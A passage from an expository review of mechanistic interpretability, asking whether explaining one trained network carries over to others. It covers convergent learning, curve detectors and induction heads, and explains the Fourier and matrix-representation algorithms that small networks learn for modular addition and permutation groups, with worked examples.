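# One Network or Many: Whether Explaining a Single Trained Network Explains Networks in General

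## Why explaining one network was thought to be enough (2015–2022)

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as understanding a neural network by reverse-engineering its internal computations. The work is slow, and researchers mostly do it on one trained network at a time. A second network trained on the same task from a different random start will have different numerical weights. The universality hypothesis is that this matters little because different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal parts. Between 2015 and 2022, the hypothesis went from a research question to something close to a working assumption, though the evidence for it was rather thin.

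### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Suppose a small one has to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each number from 0 to 112 enters as an arbitrary symbol, which a table called the embedding turns into a list of numbers. These lists then pass to a hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A last table of weights, the unembedding, combines the activations into 113 scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit. Transformers, the networks behind language models, begin and end in the same way but have many layers in between. Some of those layers consist of attention heads, which carry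 information from one position in a text to another.

The weights start as random numbers. Training adjusts them in many small steps, each of which reduces the error on some examples with known answers. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run. Two runs that differ only in seed use the same data and architecture (the arrangement of layers), but their weights differ at both the start and the end. Some of this difference is trivial, because swapping two neurons of the hidden layer along with all their connections leaves every output the same. Comparing two networks therefore requires examining what their weights compute.

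In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2022) compares explaining a network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program without its source code. The weights correspond to the program's binary file and the activations to its memory, and the engineer has to find out which variable each piece of memory holds. A network's variables are its features, which are properties of the input that it represents internally. A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted mixture of several neurons. A circuit is a part of the network, made of features and the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Olah concedes that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define satisfactorily, and different studies describe circuits at different levels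 of detail.

To test a proposed circuit, researchers use ablation, which means removing part of the network or its activations and seeing whether performance suffers. The crudest method sets the activations to zero. A less disruptive one replaces them with their average over many inputs, which removes only the information that varies between inputs. If the explanation is right, ablating the circuit should ruin performance on the task, while ablating everything else should have little effect.

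### Modular addition and permutations

The tasks in which such explanations have gone furthest come from elementary algebra. One is modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a clock, five hours after nine is two, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 12. The hours form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set. The result of a longer combination must not depend on how it is bracketed. One member, the identity (here 0), must leave every member unchanged when combined with it, and every member must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The inverse of 5 is 7, because 5 + 7 = 12, which leaves remainder 0.

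Rearrangements of objects, called permutations, also form groups. The three letters XYZ have six permutations, including the one that moves nothing. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns XYZ into YXZ and then YZX. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives XZY and then ZXY. The results differ, so order matters, unlike in addition. Five objects have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations, which form the group S5. Group composition is the task of predicting the product ab from two members a and b of a group, and modular addition is one case of it.

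Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, popularised the use of tasks of this kind in experiments. They wrote out the full table of an operation, trained a small transformer on part of it and tested whether the network could fill in the rest. They represented each member of the group by an unrelated symbol, so the network was not told that 7 follows 6 and could use only the pattern of the table. The non-zero remainders modulo 5, for example, are the powers 1, 2, 4, 3 of the number 2, so multiplying them amounts to adding exponents modulo 4. A network that receives only symbols therefore cannot distinguish multiplying these remainders from addition modulo 4. Power and colleagues point out that the same holds for any prime.

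These tasks suit anyone who wants a complete explanation. The right answer is known in every case, and the whole input space is small enough to check, with 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97 and 14,400 for S5, whereas no one can list all photographs or all sentences. Training also takes little compute. The transformers of Power and colleagues had about 400,000 weights outside the embeddings, and the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, so retraining the same network many times is practical. Mathematicians have studied groups for two centuries, so a researcher has some chance of recognising the algorithm a network has learned.

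Grokking, the phenomenon named in the paper's title, comes up throughout the later literature. It is sudden generalisation long after a network has memorised its training data. Accuracy on the training examples becomes nearly perfect early on, while accuracy on unseen examples stays close to chance for a long time and then also climbs to nearly perfect.

When a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, its training accuracy came close to 100 per cent in under 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach that level. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced the effect in networks trained on images, language and molecules. The effect matters for interpretability because a network that fills in unseen entries must contain more than a lookup table. On one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks of Power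 and colleagues only memorised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. Where their networks did generalise, plots of the output weights sometimes showed recognisable mathematics, such as a circle for modular addition. These plots hinted at a mechanism, but nobody had yet worked out what it was.

### From convergent learning to the universality hypothesis

The question of whether two networks learn the same thing is older than these tasks. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) studied it in *Convergent Learning*, using four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks closely followed the architecture of AlexNet, a well-known vision network from 2012, and were trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They performed almost equally well, classifying between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of validation images correctly.

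Equal accuracy says little about the inside, and Li and colleagues looked there neuron by neuron. They recorded each neuron's activations over the validation images, then searched the same layer of another network for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most closely. Some pairs matched almost perfectly. Many neurons had no counterpart at all, if one asks for a correlation above 0.5:

| Convolutional layer | Share of neurons in one network without a match in the other |
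|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

Part of the mismatch may come from matching neurons one to one. One network might represent the same range of faces with six neurons and another with five, which would leave one neuron unmatched. So Li and colleagues also used a weighted sum of several neurons in one network to predict a neuron in the other. On average, about five neurons were enough in the first layer, and between two and three in the second. Predictions were poor in the deeper layers, and the researchers did not fully understand why. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only sometimes, and that small groups of neurons may span the same space even though the individual neurons differ.

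Later work has not changed that mixed picture. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that networks with different seeds develop aligned activation spaces, but that the individual features of vision networks only partly match one to one. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, but their internal representations still differed measurably and they disagreed on about 3 per cent of the examples.

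Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) turned convergent learning into a research programme with their essay *Zoom In*. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The third claim is the universality hypothesis. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of almost any vision network learns the same simple edge filters. The essay argued that if later layers also hold meaningful features, it would be odd for the resemblance to stop after the first layer, and that if the features recur, one would expect similar connections between them.

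Olah and colleagues thought that correlations of the kind Li's group had measured could not establish whether networks had learned the same features, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs but are different features. They wanted researchers to characterise a feature thoroughly, then find it in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights produces it in each. Their chief example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved lines in one orientation. They gave seven kinds of evidence that such neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 detect curves, including tests with artificial images of curves and a version of the detector with weights set by hand. They also pointed to curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They called this evidence for universality "anecdotal" and left open whether such low-level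 features were typical or exceptional.

The best-documented case from the same series of articles is a less expected feature, a neuron that responds to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) locates such neurons in InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network. An analysis of the weights also found the same construction in three architectures besides InceptionV1, with a component for fine texture and a component for smooth texture set side by side. This is evidence that the networks share a circuit as well as a feature. However, it comes from the early layers, where Li's networks had agreed best.

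A systematic comparison of models was planned but did not appear in the series. Distill, the online journal that published the series, invited contributors to go through the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 one by one. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months, and the resulting article was mainly about ten neurons in one layer. They planned three articles, one on the neurons' behaviour, one on their circuits and one comparing models. The second, *Curve Circuits* by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), included an artificial network built from scratch to reproduce the learned algorithm. The third is not in the journal's list of articles in the series, understandably, since each family of neurons took months and repeating the analysis on a dozen networks was not feasible.

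### Induction heads

The next evidence came from language models. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the logit of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the logit of "sat". In small transformers, two heads in different layers do this together. The earlier head stores, at each word's position, which word came before it, and the later head uses this information to find what followed A last time.

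In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short phase early in training, when the models also abruptly got better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changing the architecture in a way that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when this improvement occurred. The researchers rate their evidence that the heads cause most of this ability as strong for small models with only attention layers, but correlational for large models.

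Outside researchers confirmed parts of the result in comments printed with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer models trained there. When his team replaced the earlier head's attention with an idealised rule, the model recovered 99 per cent of what it had lost when they ablated that head. A simple rule for the induction head recovered only about 65 per cent, so the textbook description left out a good deal. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

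No earlier finding had supported universality across such a range of model sizes. But Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. When the input is a repeated string of random words, the head must attend to the right place and copy what it finds there. Finding one in a large model shows that some head does the same job as in a small model, but not how similarly the underlying weights work.

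### One model as a model organism

Universality justified spending months on a single network. Olah and colleagues compared the situation to anatomy, where hardly anyone would study animals other than humans and a few domestic ones if every species had an unrelated body plan. If universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look up its entries in each new model. They would have to concentrate on a few socially important models if it were mostly false, and hope that these stopped changing every year. Olah and colleagues also allowed for intermediate cases, in which some lessons carry over between models and others do not.

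The most detailed study of this period relied on the hope that explaining one network would explain networks in general. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences that break off just before a name. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to". The missing name is the indirect object, "Mary", which can be found by listing the names so far and removing the one that occurs twice. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When every other head was replaced by its average activation, these 26 heads retained 87 per cent of the model's margin between the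 right and the wrong name.

The account had gaps even for one network. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over their role. A search for the most damaging combinations of ablations also found cases where the circuit and the full model behaved very differently. The circuit nevertheless became a standard example, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the same task in the same model as its test case.

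To justify studying a single set of weights, Wang and colleagues appealed to model organisms, the species that biologists study in depth for discoveries that hold beyond them. The comparison is a demanding one, because a fruit fly and a human share genes by descent, while two networks trained separately share only their task, their data and the way they learn. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions two possible reasons why that might be enough: training may favour certain solutions, or the world may contain natural concepts that any learning system would arrive at. Neither had been tested on the circuit for indirect objects. In a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, a small set of heads again directly influenced the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

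Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if the universality hypothesis holds, insights from small models will transfer to the large ones that people use, but if it fails, researchers should focus on automated methods that can interpret the large models directly. They also distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every network has the same circuits, from a weak one, in which networks share common principles but their circuits are partly arbitrary.

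It is easy to confuse two questions: whether the explanation of one trained network covers other training runs with the same data and architecture but a different seed, and whether it covers networks of other architectures and sizes. Studies of curve detectors and induction heads bore mainly on the second question, and the network-to-network correlations of 2015 on the first. By the end of 2022, none of these studies had fully reverse-engineered the same task in many separately trained networks and compared the mechanisms, though group composition was a simple enough task to try this on.

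## One network taken apart, and an algorithm for any group (early 2023)

Power and colleagues had noticed a circle in a plot of a network trained on modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, explained where such circles come from. They found that one small transformer adds modulo 113 by representing each number as an angle, adding the angles and scoring every possible answer by its distance from the sum. Soon afterwards Chughtai and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the transformer, extended this algorithm to every finite group. They then analyzed a network trained on S5, the group of permutations of five objects, to see whether it used the extended algorithm.

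### Adding numbers as angles

The numbers from 0 to n − 1 can sit at equal distances around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a is then at an angle of 2πa/n, where 2π is a full turn. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum's remainder after division by n, because a full turn leads back to the same point. More generally, at frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/n, so counting from 0 to n takes k turns.

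A network can store a point on the circle as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. With w short for 2πk/n, the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the hidden layer combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
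3. The output weights compare the sum with each possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds up the results to get the logit of c.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score peaks when c is the remainder of a + b. Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer and can serve as weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, which a single neuron of this kind cannot do.

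Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 has coordinates (−0.90, 0.43) and the number 6 has coordinates (0.62, −0.78). The identities give (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22 and (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2. The score of each answer then depends only on how many steps it is from 2, going round the circle the shorter way:

| Answer c | Steps from 2 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
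|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, and when the scores from all three are added, every wrong answer gets the same total, −0.5. This happens because the cosines of seven evenly spaced points on a circle sum to zero. One of the cosines is 1 and the other six form three equal pairs, so the three distinct values sum to −0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this kind of cancellation to show that a set of shared waves can represent a whole addition table without storing each entry separately.

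The size of the lead matters because training reduces the loss, and a larger lead means a lower loss. The network converts logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, averaged over the training data. In the example, frequency 1 alone gives the right answer a probability of 31 per cent, and the three frequencies together give it 85 per cent. Larger weights would widen either lead, but Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero.

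Modulo 113, the near misses are closer still. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost exactly a full turn. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. If the network's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) have equal weight, the answer that is off by 8 totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right one.

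### Evidence from the transformer

The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and a hidden layer of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs and generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

Periodic patterns in the network were the clue to its algorithm. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. The network received its inputs as unrelated symbols, so its embedding did not have to consist of a few waves. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, because k and 113 − k give the same cosine. The embedding had substantial components at only six of them, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Neuron activations and attention weights also varied periodically with a and b.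 These patterns show how the network represents numbers, but they don't show how it computes with them.

The output weights reveal more about the computation. Nanda and colleagues combined all the weights between the hidden neurons and the logits into one table, and found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced it with an error of under 0.55 per cent. They then measured the neurons' activations along each direction. Along the cosine direction for frequency 14, they found 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is very nearly a multiple of cos(w(a + b)), as the identity in step 2 requires. A single term of this kind explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance along each of the ten directions.

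A weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w(a + b − c)) also explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits. Replacing the network's logits with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the remaining 5 per cent did not come from a second mechanism that helped the network find the right answer.

Ablations also gave strong evidence that the network depends on the sines and cosines of a + b. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the hidden layer, the loss halved. When they removed those ten and kept everything else, it rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more networks trained with other seeds used the same algorithm at different frequencies.

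How the network multiplies in step 2 is less clear. Two of the attention heads do part of the multiplication. Their attention to each number is a wave, which multiplies the wave that the head carries forward. But each of these heads works at only one frequency, 35 or 52, so the hidden layer has to compute the products at the other three. Of the 512 neurons in that layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing them with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. But the formulas describe what the neurons output, not how they produce it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism and explains how the neurons produce their output in a related transformer whose attention is constant. In that transformer, the neurons together approximate an integral, and each contributes the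 area of one rectangle under a curve.

*Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) examines the geometry of a modulo-113 transformer with the same five frequencies. Adding angles is equivalent to multiplying complex numbers of length 1, which preserves angles between nearby directions. The paper measures how far the network's computation departs from preserving these angles when the inputs vary continuously. The task uses only the 113 whole numbers, so the computation can be distorted between them and still fit well at the numbers themselves. But the distortion does suggest caution about saying that the network "rotates" anything.

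Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues follow its growth during training. They measured how good the new mechanism was by computing the test loss using only the five frequencies. They then computed the training loss without those frequencies to see how much the network still relied on memorised pairs. Up to about epoch 1,400 the network only memorised. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the Fourier mechanism formed while test performance stayed flat, and by epoch 14,000 weight decay had removed most of the memorised material. The sudden jump in accuracy came in this last phase, when the mechanism was already in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats grokking as the most complete demonstration of such measures. Their use is limited because someone must explain the finished network before calculating them for earlier stages.

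### Groups as sets of matrices

Sines and cosines suit addition on a circle, but the permutations of five objects, which form the group S5, do not lie on one. The extension to other groups began with a conversation at a party, where Joe Benton and Sam Marks saw a connection between S5 and representation theory, which studies groups using matrices.

A matrix is a table of numbers that describes a transformation of space, such as a rotation or a reflection. Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing one transformation after the other. A representation of a group assigns a square matrix ρ(g) to each member g, so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab) for every a and b. Each matrix must be invertible, meaning another matrix undoes it. The identity of the group therefore gets the identity matrix, which leaves every point where it is. If the matrices have d rows and d columns, the representation has dimension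 d.

The simplest representations have dimension 1, so each matrix is a single number. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every member of the group, so it doesn't distinguish them. The sign representation of a permutation group assigns 1 to even permutations (those that an even number of swaps can produce) and −1 to odd ones. It respects composition because an odd permutation followed by another is even, just as (−1) × (−1) = 1.

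For larger examples, each permutation of five objects can shuffle the five coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space. This gives a representation of S5 with one unnecessary dimension, because the points whose five coordinates are all equal form a line and never move. Splitting off this line leaves the four-dimensional standard representation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, picture it as five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space, which the permutations rearrange.

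The standard representation does not split any further, which makes it irreducible. A representation is irreducible if no smaller subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, is mapped to itself by all its matrices. Every representation of a finite group is a combination of irreducible ones, and each group has only finitely many of these. S5 has seven: the trivial and sign representations, two of dimension 4, two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6. The squares of their dimensions add up to the size of the group: 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120.

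The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal, and the character of a representation is the function that gives the trace of ρ(g) for each g. A representation is faithful if it assigns a different matrix to each member of the group. The sign representation of S5 is not faithful, because it assigns 1 to 60 of the permutations and −1 to the other 60.

### Group composition via representations

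Chughtai and colleagues call their algorithm group composition via representations, or GCR. For one representation ρ, it has three steps:

1. Turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix of the inverse of c and take the trace. This gives tr ρ(abc⁻¹), the contribution to the logit of c.

If c is the right answer, then abc⁻¹ is the identity of the group and its matrix is the identity matrix, which has d ones on its diagonal and so a trace of d. No other matrix in the representation has a larger trace. Because the group is finite, we can choose coordinates in which all the matrices preserve lengths and angles, and this does not change the trace. Each diagonal entry is then the cosine of the angle between a coordinate axis and the direction to which the matrix sends it. A cosine is at most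 1, so the trace is at most d, and it equals d only if the matrix leaves every axis in place, which makes it the identity matrix. If ρ is faithful, only the right answer gives that matrix, so it alone has the largest trace. If ρ is not faithful, some wrong answers may have the same trace.

As with the Fourier algorithm, only step 2 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In step 3, the matrix of c⁻¹ is fixed for each answer, so the unembedding can store it. A network may also use several irreducible representations in parallel and add their traces. Each trace is largest at the right answer, so the peaks add together.

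The permutations of three objects, S3, are small enough to follow by hand. Put the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The six permutations are then the triangle's three rotations, by 0°, 120° and 240°, and its three reflections, each of which swaps two corners. Rotations are even and reflections are odd. Besides the trivial and sign representations, S3 has an irreducible representation of dimension 2, made up of the ordinary matrices for these movements of the plane. Let a be the reflection in the horizontal axis and b the reflection in the line at 60° to it:

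| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(a) | 1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| ρ(b) | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.87, 0.5 |
| ρ(a)ρ(b) | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.87, −0.5 |

The product is the matrix for a rotation by 240°, so that is ab. Multiplying in the opposite order gives the rotation by 120°, so the matrices also keep track of order, which ordinary numbers cannot do. Step 3 scores the six candidates as follows:

| Candidate c | Sign | Two-dimensional | Sum |
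|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 240° (right) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rotation by 0° | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rotation by 120° | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Each of the three reflections | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sign alone leaves a three-way tie, because it shows only that two odd permutations make an even one. The two-dimensional representation is faithful and picks out the right answer by itself, with a lead of 2. Adding the sign lowers the scores of the reflections, which were the closest wrong answers, and increases the lead to 3.

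Modular addition is another case of GCR. Let ρ(a) be the matrix that rotates the plane by 2πka/n. Its four entries are the cosine and sine of this angle, each twice, with a minus sign on one of the sines. Multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles, and writing out the product entry by entry gives the two trigonometric identities of the Fourier algorithm. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), twice the score that Nanda and colleagues found. So each frequency is one irreducible representation. If n is prime, all these rotations are faithful. On a 12-hour clock, however, frequency 2 gives 3 and 9 the same angle, so it could not solve the task alone.

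The correspondence explains why waves should turn up in a network that was given no trigonometry, because waves are the smallest building blocks that respect addition. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved a result of this kind for all finite groups. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their totals, under an idealised form of training on the complete table. With probability one, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation, not counting its mirror image in complex numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had no such theorem in 2023 and had to look for the representations in a trained network.

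### The S5 network

The network is simpler than the transformer and has no attention. Since order matters in S5, a and b have separate embeddings. These feed a hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the unembedding turns the activations into 120 logits. The network trained for 250,000 epochs on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs.

If the network uses GCR, its logits must be a weighted sum of characters, which can be checked without looking inside the network. Over all pairs and all answers, the logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the character of the standard representation, 0.509 with that of the sign, and zero with every other non-trivial character. Characters of different irreducible representations are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with the logits add up, and the two characters together explain 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Keeping only this part of the logits reduced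 the loss by 70 per cent. The fit is striking for 1.7 million logits, but it concerns only the output, so a different computation that produced the same logits would also pass the test.

These two representations make sense together for the same reason as in S3. The character of the standard representation is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. A right answer therefore scores 4, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by one swap, score 2. The sign representation lowers the scores of those wrong answers because they have the wrong sign. With equal weights, the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows from 2 to 3.

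Both embeddings consisted almost entirely of the same two representations, with 93 per cent of their variance in the standard and 7 per cent in the sign. An embedding of 120 unrelated symbols could spread over 120 directions, but these used only 17, one for each entry of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. The unembedding used the same 17 directions, apart from a remainder of 6 per cent. So the network keeps the information that GCR requires and discards the rest. This does not show that the network uses the information as matrices, since many other functions are weighted sums of the same entries. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), which offers a rival explanation discussed later in this report, Stander, Yu and colleagues trained networks of the same design and found no evidence of stored matrices beyond the sign representation.

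Seven of the hidden neurons served only the sign representation, 119 served only the standard one, and two never fired. For the standard neurons, terms that depend only on a explained 39.6 per cent of the variance, terms that depend only on b explained 37.1 per cent, and the matrix of the product ab explained 11.3 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent fitted none of these. The product term, which GCR relies on, was a small part of the neurons' activity, so it was important to find out which parts of that activity the network used.

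Removing the terms for a alone and b alone made no difference to the loss. Removing the product terms did:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard product term removed from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Sign product term removed from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
| Hidden activity outside the 17 output directions only | 4.80 |
| Hidden neurons replaced by exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |

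Without the standard product term, the loss was 7.55, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,900 for the right answer. Giving all 120 answers equal probability would produce a loss of only 4.79, so the network was confidently wrong. Without the sign term, the loss was almost 400 times the original, but the right answer still had a probability of about 99.9 per cent. This matches the theory, in which the standard representation can solve the task and the sign representation can only increase the right answer's lead.

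These ablations show that the network relies on a quantity that behaves like ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices from the hidden activations by a change of coordinates, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard representation. The procedure failed for representations the network had not learned, which is a useful control. In the same coordinates, the weights from the hidden layer to the logits had the pattern of a trace calculation between two 4 × 4 matrices. None of this shows how the neurons compute the product. Wu and colleagues later tried to derive mathematical guarantees of accuracy from the earlier explanations of such networks, but could not get a useful one from those explanations alone.

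Training followed the same course as in the transformer, but more slowly. The network memorised its examples within about 2,000 epochs, the general mechanism continued to form until epoch 87,000, and the memorised material was mostly gone by epoch 120,000. The sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. Between those points, the network had a correct general rule that could not solve the task.

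### How far the multiplication is understood

For the sign, Chughtai and colleagues could read the whole computation directly from the neurons. Write x and y for the signs of a and b, each of them 1 or −1, and R(t) for a neuron's output, which is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Four neurons are enough to multiply the signs:

R(x + y) + R(−x − y) − R(x − y) − R(−x + y) = 2xy

If both permutations are even, the first neuron outputs 2 and the others output 0, so the total is 2. If both are odd, only the second neuron outputs 2, and the total is again 2. If the signs differ, one of the last two outputs 2, and the minus sign makes the total −2. The trained network had seven such neurons, with some duplication. Four responded when the signs agreed, raising the logits of even permutations and lowering those of odd ones. The other three responded when the signs differed and had the opposite effect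 on the logits.

This works perfectly because a sign has only two possible values. The standard representation requires multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 64 multiplications by the usual method. At four neurons each, that would be 256 neurons, more than twice the 119 available. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that networks use a more efficient scheme, such as Strassen's method, but even that needs 49 multiplications, or 196 neurons at the same rate. The network must therefore share neurons between products or compute only an approximation.

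Chughtai and colleagues think the network multiplies only approximately. Neurons that squared their totals could multiply any two numbers exactly, since xy is a quarter of (x + y)² − (x − y)², but neurons that set negative totals to zero cannot do this in general. They attribute the by-products in the hidden layer to this imperfect multiplication, and think it also explains why characters account for only 85 per cent of the logits. This is plausible, but they did not trace the multiplication through the 119 neurons as they had for the sign. Their evidence for the central step of GCR therefore came from what went into the hidden layer, what came out and which parts mattered.

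The algorithm also leaves the choice of representations open. S5 has six non-trivial irreducible representations, and all except the sign are faithful. Any selection that includes at least one faithful representation can identify the right answer, so 62 selections would work. This network had learned one of them, and taking it apart could not show whether a different seed would have led to another.

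## About a hundred networks compared, and the case for a catalogue of circuits (2023)

To see what other seeds would produce, Chughtai and colleagues trained 56 networks, using two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, and then 50 more on S5 alone. By their measures, all of these networks used GCR, the algorithm that turns group members into matrices, multiplies them and uses a trace to compare the result with each answer. But the networks did not all use the same matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that analysing one network is not enough to understand how networks in general perform a task, and that researchers should compare many networks and list the circuits they find.

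### Seven groups and an automated analysis

Two of the seven groups are cyclic, meaning that composition is addition modulo 113 in one and modulo 118 in the other. Two are dihedral groups, D59 and D61, which consist of all the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and so have 118 and 122 members. The others are S5, S6 (the 720 permutations of six objects) and A5 (the 60 even permutations of five objects). One architecture was the plain network with a single hidden layer that Chughtai and colleagues had already analysed on S5. The other was a one-layer transformer of the kind that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

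Reverse-engineering the first S5 network had taken a good deal of manual work. For the rest, Chughtai and colleagues turned the same measurements into a routine:

1. Write down the matrices of the group's irreducible representations.
2. Correlate the network's logits with the character of each representation. A representation counts as learned if the correlation is above 0.005.
3. Measure how much of the embeddings and the unembedding lies in the directions that belong to the learned representations, and how much of the hidden activity consists of terms for a, for b and for the product ab.
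4. Remove the product terms of the learned representations from the hidden layer and compute the loss. Then keep only those terms and compute it again.

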